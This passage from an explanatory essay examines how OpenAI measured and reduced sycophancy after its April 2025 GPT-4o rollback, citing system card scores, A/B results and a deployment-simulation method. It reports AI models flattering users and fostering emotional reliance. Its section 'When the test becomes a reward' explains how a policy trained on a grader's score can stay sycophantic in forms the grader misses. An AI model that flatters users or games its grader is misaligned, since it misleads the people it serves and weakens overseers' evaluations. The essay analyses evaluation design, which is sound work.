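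After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might filter out flattery that people soon tire of, but someone who depends on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for a long time.

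Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged outside verification. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released that August, gave the first figures. OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and had used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. Unlike the April tests, these tests counted sycophantic responses in a random sample.

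Some outside evidence also suggests that GPT-5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder, and OpenAI still had a commercial reason to want a model that people enjoyed. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

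OpenAI's later tests focus on more severe harms. For an update that month, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance. Neither the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a section on sycophancy, though both cover mental health. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but a test for dependence or delusion would not detect a model that merely praises a poor business plan.

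GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 for avoiding emotional reliance, compared with 0.995 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a useful change of practice, OpenAI then also looked for unsafe responses during its online experiments and found no increase. Experiments with real users can thus provide evidence about their welfare as well as their preferences.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a check that OpenAI can run before releasing a model. The new model is given real conversations with the previous model, each cut off after a user's message, and writes the next response. An automated judge then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. A broader search of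 the same responses can also reveal unlisted faults, and OpenAI lacked such a search in April 2025.

The 20 categories include emotional reliance but not sycophancy. For emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 responses, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The method also replaces only one response at a time, so it can miss problems that build up as a user and a model react to each other.

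### When the test becomes a reward

A dedicated sycophancy test would probably have given OpenAI a clearer warning in April 2025. But once the company uses the test's score as a reward, a better score is weaker evidence of improvement, because the policy can raise its reward either by avoiding sycophancy or by being sycophantic in ways the grader misses. In its section on sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader used in training also produced the reported results.

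Suppose a grader recognises gushing praise but not quiet agreement with a false claim. Before training, 10% of responses contain the praise and another 5% the quiet agreement. After training, the praise has fallen to 2% and the quiet agreement has risen to 6%. The grader reports an 80% fall in sycophancy, but the total has fallen by only 47%, from 15% to 8%. Measuring on fresh conversations, as OpenAI did in its A/B tests, would show that the policy had not just learned the test prompts, but the same grader would still miss the quiet agreement.

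OpenAI has tested other behaviour in ways that are more independent of training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer. The researchers built the test after training and did not train on it. In tests of resistance to jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. For sycophancy, developers could keep one grader and some kinds of conversation out of training. They could also count how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one, as Naveed and Fain did. This measure relies on an answer key, so a grader's preference for flattery cannot bias it.

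A test that developers use only to block launches still loses some independence, because they will keep adjusting the model until it passes. But choosing among a handful of candidates exploits a grader's mistakes far less than rewarding the policy at every step of training.
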